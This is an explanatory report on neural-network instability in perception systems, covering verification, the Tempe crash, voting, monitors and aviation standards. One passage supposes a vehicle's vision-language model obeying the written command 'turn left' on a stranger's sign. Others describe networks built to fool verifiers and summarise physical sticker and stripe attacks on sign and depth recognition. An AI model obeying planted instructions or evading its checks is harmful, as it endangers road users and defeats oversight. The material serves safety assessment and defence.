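| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
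| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 1/255 per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Convolutional networks, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Networks trained for certificates, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | not stated | 1/255 to 8/255 per pixel | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Networks with most or all weights ±1, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

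The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but the verifier finished every VGG-16 task and left more than a third of the transformer tasks undecided. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and on the allowed change, which in some VGG-16 tasks was limited to one pixel.

A certified change can be very small. The camera movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter or 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera on a moving vehicle shifts between frames.

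In the competition, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the overall winner. This may reflect a better method or a bug. The organizers penalize a false proof only if some program finds a harmful change, and the designers of these tasks had already removed most of the images for which a search could find one. In another set of tasks, the organizers penalized 7 of ACT's 72 answers.

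One benchmark used α,β-CROWN on networks trained to be easier to certify, with 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are four of the six networks.

| Network and limit | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
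| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255, standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because some undecided images may be stable. The wide CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy lies between 60.3 and 74.6 percent, so it could be more robust than the standard network even though its certified accuracy is lower.

At 8/255, the true figure lies between 35.5 and 36.8 percent, so faster verification would hardly help. The best adversarially trained networks classify about 75 percent of inputs correctly under AutoAttack at the same limit, but that accuracy is not proven. A developer who wants certificates at this limit therefore has to accept a much less accurate network.

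### Certificates that rounding broke

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks and the verifiers themselves round their results, and either kind of rounding can invalidate a certificate.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example of rounding in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. The network has one input and two weights, about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ and −1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, and its label depends only on whether the input is positive or negative. To bound how steeply the scores can change, the certifier needs the length of the difference between the weights, about 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸. Computing a length normally involves squaring, but this square is too small for a 32-bit number and rounds to zero.

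A limit of zero would mean that no change to the input can move the margin. The certifier would then treat an input of 1 as safe from changes of any size, although lowering it to −1 flips the label. The new certifier, whose method has been proved correct, gives a limit of 7.3 × 10⁻¹². This is far above the true value, but an overestimate makes the certifier more cautious.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in both the certifier and the network. A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The solution is to use the exact network's constant L and add a separate allowance for rounding. If rounding can move any score by at most ρ, it can distort the margin by up to 2ρ at both the original and the altered input. The computed margin must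 therefore exceed 2Lε + 4ρ instead of 2Lε.

The researchers had found harmful changes that disproved the ordinary certificates for some inputs, and their new certifier rejected all of those inputs. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where the drop was larger.

An allowance for rounding has to match the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of a machine's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. The earlier sum 7 + 4 − 5, which came to 5 or 6 depending on the order, shows how this could work. A unit that subtracts 5 from the result outputs 0 on one machine and 1 on another. Later layers can amplify this difference until it determines the label.

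Such networks misled every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, but a dishonest supplier could build one deliberately.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge verifiers. In earlier years, the VNN-COMP organizers accepted an altered input as a counterexample if it met the conditions within a small tolerance. One program could prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another program's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly on one fixed version of the software. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and 3,164 correct ones.

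The errors in the competition have various causes, including ordinary bugs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark aimed specifically at rounding errors, on which 3 percent of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

Even a valid certificate covers only one input and the points within ε of it. The next frame from a camera will almost never be that close to any of 10,000 certified test images. The share of test images with a certificate only estimates how often new images could be certified. A system could instead certify each frame as it arrives. Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant are fast enough for this, but a verifier that splits cases may need minutes per frame, while a new frame arrives every thirtieth of a second.

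### Summarizing many images in one number

Robust accuracy depends on the chosen limit ε and does not show how far each image's robustness radius is from that limit. Suppose two networks label the same 100 images correctly, with the following robustness radii.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of 75 images | 0.032 | 0.100 |
| Radius of the other 25 images | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 (0.0314) | 75% | 75% |
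| Average radius | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| Radius that at least 95% of images reach | 0.030 | 0.001 |

The two networks have the same robust accuracy. Network B has the larger average radius, but a quarter of its labels can flip after a change of less than one brightness level. An engineer who cares about the worst cases should prefer network A.

*Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing networks by the quantity in the last row. Despite its name, the robustness margin is a distance between inputs, not a gap between scores. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, such as 5 percent, and the margin is the largest change at which no more than that share of images fail. Choosing a failure rate is usually easier than choosing ε, because engineers already set such rates for other products.

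Exact radii are hard to compute, so the measure is often based on lower bounds from a verifier. Kielhöfer and colleagues tested two ways to estimate it from a sample of images. The first makes no assumption about how the radii are distributed and needed at least 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks. The second assumes that the radii follow a log-normal distribution and needed about 100. Both methods give confidence intervals. The measure covers only images that the network labels correctly, so accuracy has to be reported with it, because a very inaccurate network can still score well.

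### Missing confidence intervals

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers, published from 2019 to 2026, that reported improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2 and 10 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The choice of test images alone can create uncertainty of this size. If a verifier certifies about half of 100 randomly chosen images, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. With 10,000 images, it extends about 1 point.

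The random seed used in training adds further uncertainty. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping when each reached 99.4 percent accuracy. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of 100 digits to certify that changes of up to 0.007 per pixel would not alter the network's classification. On average it certified 54 percent of the digits, but the standard deviation between networks was 29 percentage points, and the best and worst networks differed by 83. For networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points, depending on the size of the change.

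Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements may be no larger than the variation between seeds. Their evidence is suggestive but limited. They used ordinary training, whereas much of the work they surveyed used training designed to produce certificates, whose results may vary less between seeds. They also counted only successful proofs, so a digit on which the verifier ran out of time counted the same as an unstable one. Some of the variation may therefore come from differences in how hard the networks were to verify.

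A developer could train several networks and keep the one with the most certificates. This would probably have worked for MNIST, where networks that did well on 50 of the digits also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For the Mars photographs, the correlation was as low as 0.31 at one size of change, so the network that did best on one set of images did not reliably do better than the others on another set.

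### Repeats and close variants

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently 18 general multimodal models, which accept both text and pictures, answer questions that most people find easy. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, their average score fell to 86 percent, and individual scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. The score of one model outside the top five fell to 18.6 percent, although it could solve nearly every group at least some of the time.

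This score mixes nondeterminism with instability. A model that always gets one variant right and another wrong has a problem closer to instability, although a variant can differ from the original by more than a small perturbation. Kelly and colleagues also define a score for repeats of a single question, which measures nondeterminism alone.

The exam's easy questions concentrate on known weaknesses, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Problems with visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months. The results are good evidence that single tries overstate these models' reliability,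 but they do not measure how often a vehicle's image classifier changes its label.

### Testing inputs and weights together

Several of the measures for inputs have counterparts for weights. Engineers can count the labels that change after a conversion, or measure accuracy under simulated noise and bit flips. Evans and Tanner's guarantee corresponds to a certificate. Levene and Harris mention a 2009 measure that uses random sampling, as theirs does, but perturbs the weights.

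Researchers seldom change inputs and weights in the same test. The benchmarks described for VNN-COMP 2026 let inputs vary within set limits but keep each network's weights fixed. The studies of bit flips, analog noise and rounding discussed earlier mostly used unaltered images.

Testing input changes and weight changes separately can miss a failure that occurs when both change. In the linear classifier with a margin of 3, a 4 percent change to every input (0.02), chosen to reduce the margin, lowers it by 2. A 4 percent change to every weight (0.004), chosen the same way, also lowers it by 2. Either change alone leaves the label the same, but together they lower the margin to about −1 and flip the label.

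If the change to the weights is permanent, as with rounding to eight bits, engineers can avoid this gap by running the input tests on the converted network. A certificate for the original network does not carry over to the converted one. Analog noise and memory faults are harder to test for, because the weights can change again after the test. Engineers have to sample many disturbed versions of the network and test each one on altered inputs, or use a bound that covers simultaneous changes to inputs and weights.

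## From unstable labels to unreliable perception

The measures in the previous section describe a network on its own. In a vehicle, other software receives the network's labels and decides whether to steer or brake. The argument that unstable labels make the whole system unreliable has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A perception system in use never receives exactly the same input twice.
2. Some labels flip within the range over which inputs normally vary.
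3. Tests cover only a sample of the inputs that the system will receive.
4. Flips can coincide across frames, across sensors and across a whole fleet of vehicles that run the same weights.
5. A good test score therefore does not establish how often the system will fail in use.

### Inputs, flips and samples

Few people dispute that sensor noise keeps inputs from ever repeating exactly. This matters when a scene lies near a decision boundary, because a small change in the input can then change the label. The best objection is that such variation does no harm, which is true of a thermometer. It never measures exactly the same air twice, but it works well because a small change in the air makes only a small change in the reading.

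Labels flip within normal variation, as the tests with one-pixel shifts showed, but engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch point out that many of these flips are harmless. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, note that labeling a person as road is more dangerous than labeling a bus as a truck. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, give the example of a car driving at 30 kilometers per hour that misses a pedestrian 500 meters away. The rate at which labels flip therefore does not measure how often the system fails. It is hard to know in advance which flips are harmless, because that depends on the software that receives the labels.

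Every product test uses a sample, and a long enough run without failures puts a limit on the failure rate if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Road data rarely meet either condition. Abrecht and colleagues point out that rare events may be missing from the data, that new things such as electric scooters appear on the roads, and that a test set full of large, unobstructed objects makes a detector look better than it is. Willers and colleagues add that engineers record data in sequences. A million frames from 1,000 drives may therefore provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

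### How a flip reaches the brakes

A typical driving system works in stages. A detector draws a box around each object in a frame and gives it a class and a confidence score. A tracker links each object's boxes across successive frames and uses them to calculate its speed. Prediction software uses the object's class and past positions to estimate where it will go next, and a planner decides whether to steer or brake.

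A small change in the image can interrupt this process at the start. If the detector's confidence in an object falls just below its threshold, the object is missing from the detector's output for that frame, although it is still visible in the image. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video, calls this "detector flicker". The tracker may then drop the object and have no speed estimate for it when it reappears. If the object is still detected but its class changes, the prediction software may apply a different rule to it. The planner receives only the resulting path, so the car may brake late or not at all. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 10 meters during each half second of delay.

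### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
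|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

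The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. Whenever the pedestrian's class changed, the software stopped using her past positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. When the class briefly stayed the same, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane.

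At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Uber had designed the system to delay hard braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms could otherwise cause violent maneuvers. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the system only began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 miles per hour.

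The crash is good evidence that label changes can disrupt path prediction, even when none of the labels is correct, but weaker evidence that stable labels would have saved the pedestrian. A constant label of "bicycle" would have preserved her past positions, but also the assumption that bicycles follow their lane. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

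The crash had other causes. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The crash does not show that the classifier was sensitive to tiny perturbations. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the SUV covered about 350 feet and the pedestrian walked from the turning lanes into its path, so the sensor data changed substantially. The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A person pushing a bicycle may also have been rare in the training data. The repeated label changes from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact look most like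 instability, but the SUV moved 72 feet in that time. To test for sensitivity, someone would have to alter one recorded lidar scan slightly, leave everything else fixed and see whether the label changed.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. The company also made the software account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks and removed the delay before emergency braking. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's own estimate that the new software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That estimate covers several changes at once. Still, keeping past positions is a sensible repair because it makes a change of class less harmful without requiring a more stable classifier.

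Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even 50,000 independent trips without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 6 in 100,000.

### Voting over several frames

Engineers can reasonably object that no sensible system acts on a single label. A simple remedy is to use the label assigned to at least three of five consecutive frames.

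Suppose that each label is wrong with probability 0.01 and that the errors are independent and agree on the same wrong class. The vote fails if three, four or five labels are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about once in 100,000 votes. If the five labels are always wrong together, the vote fails once in 100, exactly as often as a single label.

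Real systems lie between these extremes. In the table's model, some wrong labels come from difficult scenes in which all five labels are wrong, the rest occur independently, and the overall error rate stays at 1 percent. The last column is for a system that processes 30 frames a second and takes a new vote for every five frames.

| Share of wrong labels from difficult scenes | Vote fails about once in | Failed votes per hour |
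|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 22 |
| All | 100 | 216 |

Even if only a tenth of the errors come from difficult scenes, the vote fails about 100 times as often as it would with independent errors. An engineer who knows the single-frame error rate but not how the errors cluster therefore cannot predict how well the vote will work.

Voting helps with brief gaps in detection. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) describes a pedestrian partly hidden by roadside plants during five frames of a drive. A network that processed each frame separately missed the pedestrian in the first and third frames, so a three-of-five vote would have detected the pedestrian. A method that used information from earlier frames detected the pedestrian in all five.

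Other gaps last much longer. In the road test by Vassilev and colleagues, the detectors lost a partly hidden stop sign for about 3 meters. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes more than a second to travel that far, or about 40 frames at 30 frames a second. *PaniCar* (2025) studied the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, which can make a detector lose a vehicle in view. The researchers combined one detector with three trackers, and none made up for the lost detections. The errors are far from independent because a flashing light affects many frames in a row.

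Remembering objects for longer can bridge longer gaps in detection, but it also preserves mistakes. *Albireo* keeps a recent confident detection through at most two missed frames. In early trials, keeping objects for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because boxes stayed on the screen after the objects had moved. Requiring several detections before reporting an object can also leave it missing for several frames after a brief flicker.

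### The same weights in every car

Cars of the same model often run the same network. All of Uber's test vehicles of the type involved in the Tempe crash used the same software, so another one in place of the car that crashed would have had the same weaknesses.

Suppose that each of 1,000 cars fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one car fails each day, and six or more fail on the same day only 0.06 percent of the time. If the cars always fail together, all 1,000 fail on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same, but a 100-day test would show about 100 failures in the first case and, with 90 percent probability, none in the second.

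The cars are unlikely to all fail at the same time, because they drive through different scenes. But a new type of road sign, the first snow of the winter or a faulty software update can affect many of them on the same day. Willers and colleagues point out that an attacker also benefits, because altering a roadside object is easier than breaking into each vehicle's computer. However, one correction to the shared software can fix every car.

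The argument correctly concludes that a test score alone cannot establish the failure rate, but it doesn't imply that the rate is high. A system with an unstable classifier can still be reliable if other components catch the label changes before they matter, and consistently wrong labels can make a system unreliable even when its classifier is stable.

### Stickers on stop signs

Researchers have tried for years to fool driving systems with objects that an attacker could put on a road. From 2017 on, several teams printed stickers and posters that made sign detectors miss a stop sign or detect one that was not there. Three of these teams reported success rates of 60.5, 63.5 and 98.8 percent in hiding signs from the networks they had designed their attacks for. But most of this work used academic networks, not the systems in cars that people can buy.

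Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the three attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. They recreated the attacks on two public networks, printed the altered stop and speed limit signs, and drove each car past them at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The car recognized the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, which both involved the same car and a stop sign. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6.7 percent of runs, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests on other networks.

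One likely reason is that many cars store the signs they detect in memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues placed a sign in view of each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

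If an attack succeeds with probability x at each of m independent moments, it hides a real sign with probability xᵐ and creates a false one with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these probabilities are 3 percent and 97 percent. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to the three hiding attacks on the networks they were designed for. The average success rates per frame were 57, 87 and 48 percent, but the estimated chances of hiding the sign from a car with memory were 7, 45 and 5 percent.

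Memory cannot fully explain the results, though. The one car that showed no memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign detection, while the car that missed the altered stop signs did have memory. The networks inside the cars probably also differ from those used to design the stickers. The formula assumes that success at one moment is independent of success at the next, although the same sticker is present throughout. If the successes tend to coincide, hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts.

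The low speed may also have favored the cars by giving them more time to detect each sign. If an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 in each second and must hide the sign over the last 30 meters, the same formula gives it a success rate of about 24 percent at 5 miles per hour and 79 percent at 30 miles per hour. Three runs are also too few to rule out attacks that work some of the time. Even an attack that succeeds on 63 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of failing three times in a row.

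The tests are therefore good evidence that attacks on academic networks often do not work on commercial cars, but weak evidence that those cars are safe from attacks. They also show why a flip rate for single frames is a poor guide to how a whole system behaves. A car's memory of earlier detections protects it when it briefly misses a real sign, but also makes a brief false detection last longer.

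### Stripes that change the distance

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. Software matches each point in the left image to the same point in the right image and measures the shift between them in pixels. The shift is larger for closer objects. For example, with cameras 0.3 meters apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance in meters is 300 divided by the shift, so a shift of 30 pixels means the object is 10 meters away.

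Now suppose the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. The software can match each stripe with the correct one or its neighbors, so shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all fit about equally well. The corresponding distances are 15, 10 and 7.5 meters.

In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported tests of this problem on several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, warned that regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The university's account shows that the effect is possible but gives no success rates or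 error sizes.

A striped patch does not always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes a test in which a small patch with a simple repeated pattern appeared to be 7.1 meters away when it was 7 meters away. The paper concludes that small patches need a more carefully structured pattern. The Florida team found that small patterns can work if an attacker places them well.

The Florida team developed two kinds of defense. For conventional algorithms, the software recognizes repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong match. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the defenses in simulations and on a real vehicle.

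### Visible changes and small ones

The stickers, posters and projected patterns in these physical tests are visible to people and change many pixels by much more than 8/255, so they are not small perturbations in the sense used for certificates. The stop signs are still evidence that a network can change its answer when a person would not, because people can read a stop sign with stickers on it. The stereo problem, by contrast, also affects algorithms that contain no neural network, because the repeated pattern makes the two images consistent with several distances.

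A vehicle that uses a vision-language model might treat the words "turn left" on a stranger's sign as an instruction. The model may have read the sign correctly and be wrong only to follow it, so more stable labels would not correct the mistake. A certificate of robustness to small pixel changes would not cover a written command or a large sticker.

Visible and invisible changes can lead to the same accident, so risk assessments often group them. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, treat a lack of robustness as both a safety problem and a security problem. They assign a high risk to a sticker that makes another vehicle look like empty road, because the possible harm is severe, although an attacker needs physical access. These ratings are based on expert judgment rather than measured frequencies.

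### Medical scans

A medical classifier often has to decide from a single image, so no later frame can correct a flipped label. In the search described earlier, Wang, Zhang and colleagues could make tiny changes to 21 to 27 percent of medical images so that the label stayed correct on one GPU but became wrong on several others.

Running the classifier five times on the same machine and taking a vote would not help if the machine is deterministic, because all five labels would be the same. Voting over slightly altered copies of the scan could help, but the copies share whatever made the original difficult. A radiologist who reads the scan without seeing the computer's label is a more independent check.

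### Combining different sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, such as cameras, radar and lidar. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss the pedestrian one time in 10,000. If they fail in the same situations, both will miss the pedestrian one time in 100. Combining different types of sensor helps because they tend to fail for different reasons. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected light, so it doesn't have to match stripes between two images, as a stereo camera does. A second stereo camera of the same kind would provide much less protection.

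Fusion also needs a rule for when sensors disagree. Willers and colleagues suggest weighting each sensor by its confidence, which works only if the confidence is well calibrated. Neural networks are often overconfident, so a wrong camera result with high confidence can outweigh a correct radar result with lower confidence.

The Tempe crash shows that having several sensors does not guarantee reliable perception. Uber's SUV had lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software gave priority to some sensors and to more recent detections. When the classification passed from radar to lidar, the label changed from "vehicle" to "other" and the system lost the object's history. The way the system combined its sensors therefore contributed to the changing labels.

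### Monitors that watch the network

A run-time monitor checks a network during operation and triggers a safer action, such as slowing down, when it detects a possible error. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reviews many designs, some of which examine the image and others the network's internal signals or output. A simple output monitor could count how often an object's class changes. It would have counted several changes in Tempe, but it would miss the error if a network gave the same wrong label in every frame.

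Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs instead, because a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. An image near a decision boundary, for example, may look ordinary.

Current monitors can fall far short of that standard. *TRIM* (2026) tested a monitor that uses the internal signals of a network that locates objects in three dimensions. The table shows how many false alarms the monitor's best version raised when set to catch a given share of the errors.

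| Errors caught | False alarms when there was no error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At 99 percent, every version raised false alarms in more than 91 percent of the cases without an error. In a separate comparison at 95 percent, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false alarm rate from 82.6 to 77.4 percent.

Suppose the network makes an error in 1 percent of 10,000 cases. A monitor that catches 80 percent of the errors and has the false alarm rate in the table gives 80 correct alarms and about 4,970 false ones. A car that braked at every alarm would be useless and probably dangerous to the traffic behind it. Uber held back emergency braking because of the same problem. The monitor could still be useful for gentler actions, such as increasing the distance to the car ahead or saving the data for engineers to examine.

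### Bounds on the whole loop

A more ambitious approach is to prove that the vehicle stays safe even if its perception is slightly wrong. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes doing this in two steps. The first calculates how far a limited change in the image can move the network's estimate, much as a verifier does for a certificate. The second calculates every position the vehicle could reach if the estimate is wrong by up to that amount.

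Lane keeping provides a simple example. Let x be the car's distance from the center of its lane, and suppose that the controller corrects 20 percent of the estimated distance at each step. If the estimate can be wrong by up to η meters and wind can push the car by up to 0.02 meters per step, the next distance is at most

0.8x + 0.2η + 0.02.

A car that starts within η + 0.1 meters of the center therefore never leaves that range. If it has 0.5 meters to spare on each side, it stays in its lane as long as the perception error never exceeds 0.4 meters. This guarantee holds even if errors occur in every frame and all point in the same direction. It is stronger than a calculation based on voting because it does not require the errors to be independent.

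Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the two steps separately because they lacked a suitable example and the method was not yet efficient enough to combine them. For the first step, they used small networks that judge whether a handwritten digit is even (0) or odd (1). For one of these networks, the calculated error bound across 100 images averaged about 0.1, with a maximum of 0.29. The method also assumes that the network is perfectly accurate on undisturbed images. They could relax this assumption if they had a bound on the network's errors on such images, but finding one is very difficult.

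Bounds of this kind suit quantities that change gradually, such as a position in a lane, but a label flip can cause a sudden jump. If a pedestrian disappears from the list of objects, the system has no estimate of the pedestrian's position, so a 0.4-meter limit on estimation error gives no protection.

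## What safety standards ask for

Engineers who build flight controls or brakes have to show a regulator how thoroughly they tested the software. For conventional software, much of this evidence is test coverage. Requirements coverage means every written requirement has at least one test, and structural coverage means the tests exercise all of the code. Neither provides much evidence about whether a neural network is stable.

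### Why code coverage misses instability

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets three grades of structural coverage. The lowest requires the tests to run every statement. The next also requires them to make every decision in the code come out both true and false. The highest, for the most critical software, requires them to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

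Coverage works well when programmers write the rules. For example, a program might sound a warning if an aircraft descends below 800 feet with its landing gear up. The limit of 800 is in the code, so a tester knows to try 799 and 801. The program treats 500 and 600 feet alike, so a test at one is good evidence about the other.

The toy classifier's code computes two sums and compares them. Testing it on one picture of a car and one of an airplane runs every statement and produces both outcomes of the comparison, which meets all three grades. But these two tests do not show where the decision boundary lies, because it depends on the four weights, which the program reads as data.

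A stricter rule could require tests that cover every possible on/off combination of the hidden units, but these tests could still miss a label change between two nearby inputs. In the small network used earlier to explain verification, the inputs (1, 0.83) and (1, 0.81) both switch on both hidden units, yet they get different labels because the margin is 0.05 for the first and −0.05 for the second.

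Requirements coverage has a similar weakness. A requirement such as "detect the runway from three kilometers in daylight" applies to an enormous number of images, but one passing test is enough to count it as covered.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts that existing methods are "not adapted to cover learning processes". It still asks for conventional assurance of the software that runs the network, which is sensible because code coverage can expose unused code or a wrongly programmed convolution. For the network itself, EASA asks for tests that cover the operating conditions, including every combination of values for each pair of operating parameters. Ten parameters with five levels each give 1,125 pairs of values to cover, compared with almost 10 million full combinations. The tests will then include fog together with a low sun, for example. But two frames that differ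 by one grey level have the same fog and sun, so stability needs separate tests.

### Three objectives that sound alike

EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) covers systems that assist people or work with them under their oversight. Three of its numbered objectives concern stability or robustness.

| Objective | What changes | Examples |
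|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) | The training data or settings | Replaced examples, wrong labels, different starting weights |
| Stability of the trained model (LM-12) | The input, slightly | Sensor noise, in both ordinary and rare conditions |
| Robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13) | The input, through difficult conditions or deliberate changes | Snow, fog, inputs unlike the training data, adversarial examples |

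The first objective concerns differences between trained networks, such as Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreeing on a tenth of labels. The second is closest to instability as defined here. Adversarial examples fall under the third objective, even when the change is tiny. An applicant could therefore show that the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs tolerates sensor noise of 0.04 per input, and only the robustness tests would reveal that a deliberately chosen change of the same size flips the label.

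EASA defines a model as stable if any two inputs less than δ apart give outputs less than ε apart. For a classifier, what this means depends on whether the output is the list of scores or the label. Suppose it is the list of scores, with distance measured by the largest single change. Changing each input of the toy classifier by less than 0.05 moves neither score by more than 0.105, so the classifier meets the definition at every input with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.11. Yet a change of 0.049 can still turn "car" into "airplane". If the output is the label, no useful classifier can meet the definition everywhere. An applicant therefore has to state which output and which inputs the claim covers, and an assessor should be wary of a claim about scores alone.

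The Concept Paper gives no values for δ or ε. Applicants choose the measures and acceptable levels, and the perturbation should represent the system's operating conditions. The paper also leaves the test method largely open. EASA asks for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability and for test cases on the trained model's stability and robustness. It considers formal verification promising for robustness, though so far limited to the neighborhood of individual inputs.

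### Converted weights and damaged weights

EASA requires applicants to document any pruning or quantization of the weights and assess its effect. They must also repeat the stability and robustness tests on the version that will run on the aircraft. If they trained the network on different hardware or with different mathematical libraries, they have to assess those differences too, unless they verify all of the network's properties on the final hardware.

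These objectives would catch many of the problems that Rane found in converted networks, but much depends on how far the converted network's outputs are allowed to differ from the original's. EASA lets applicants set this tolerance. A tolerance on accuracy alone would have accepted some networks with many changed labels, so a limit on the share of changed labels would be more informative.

The stability tests cover fluctuations in the input. Flipped bits in memory fall under conventional hardware assurance and the safety assessment of the whole system instead. The Concept Paper also notes that existing hardware guidance does not account for some features of GPUs, including "non-deterministic pipelining", and that they will need their own guidance.

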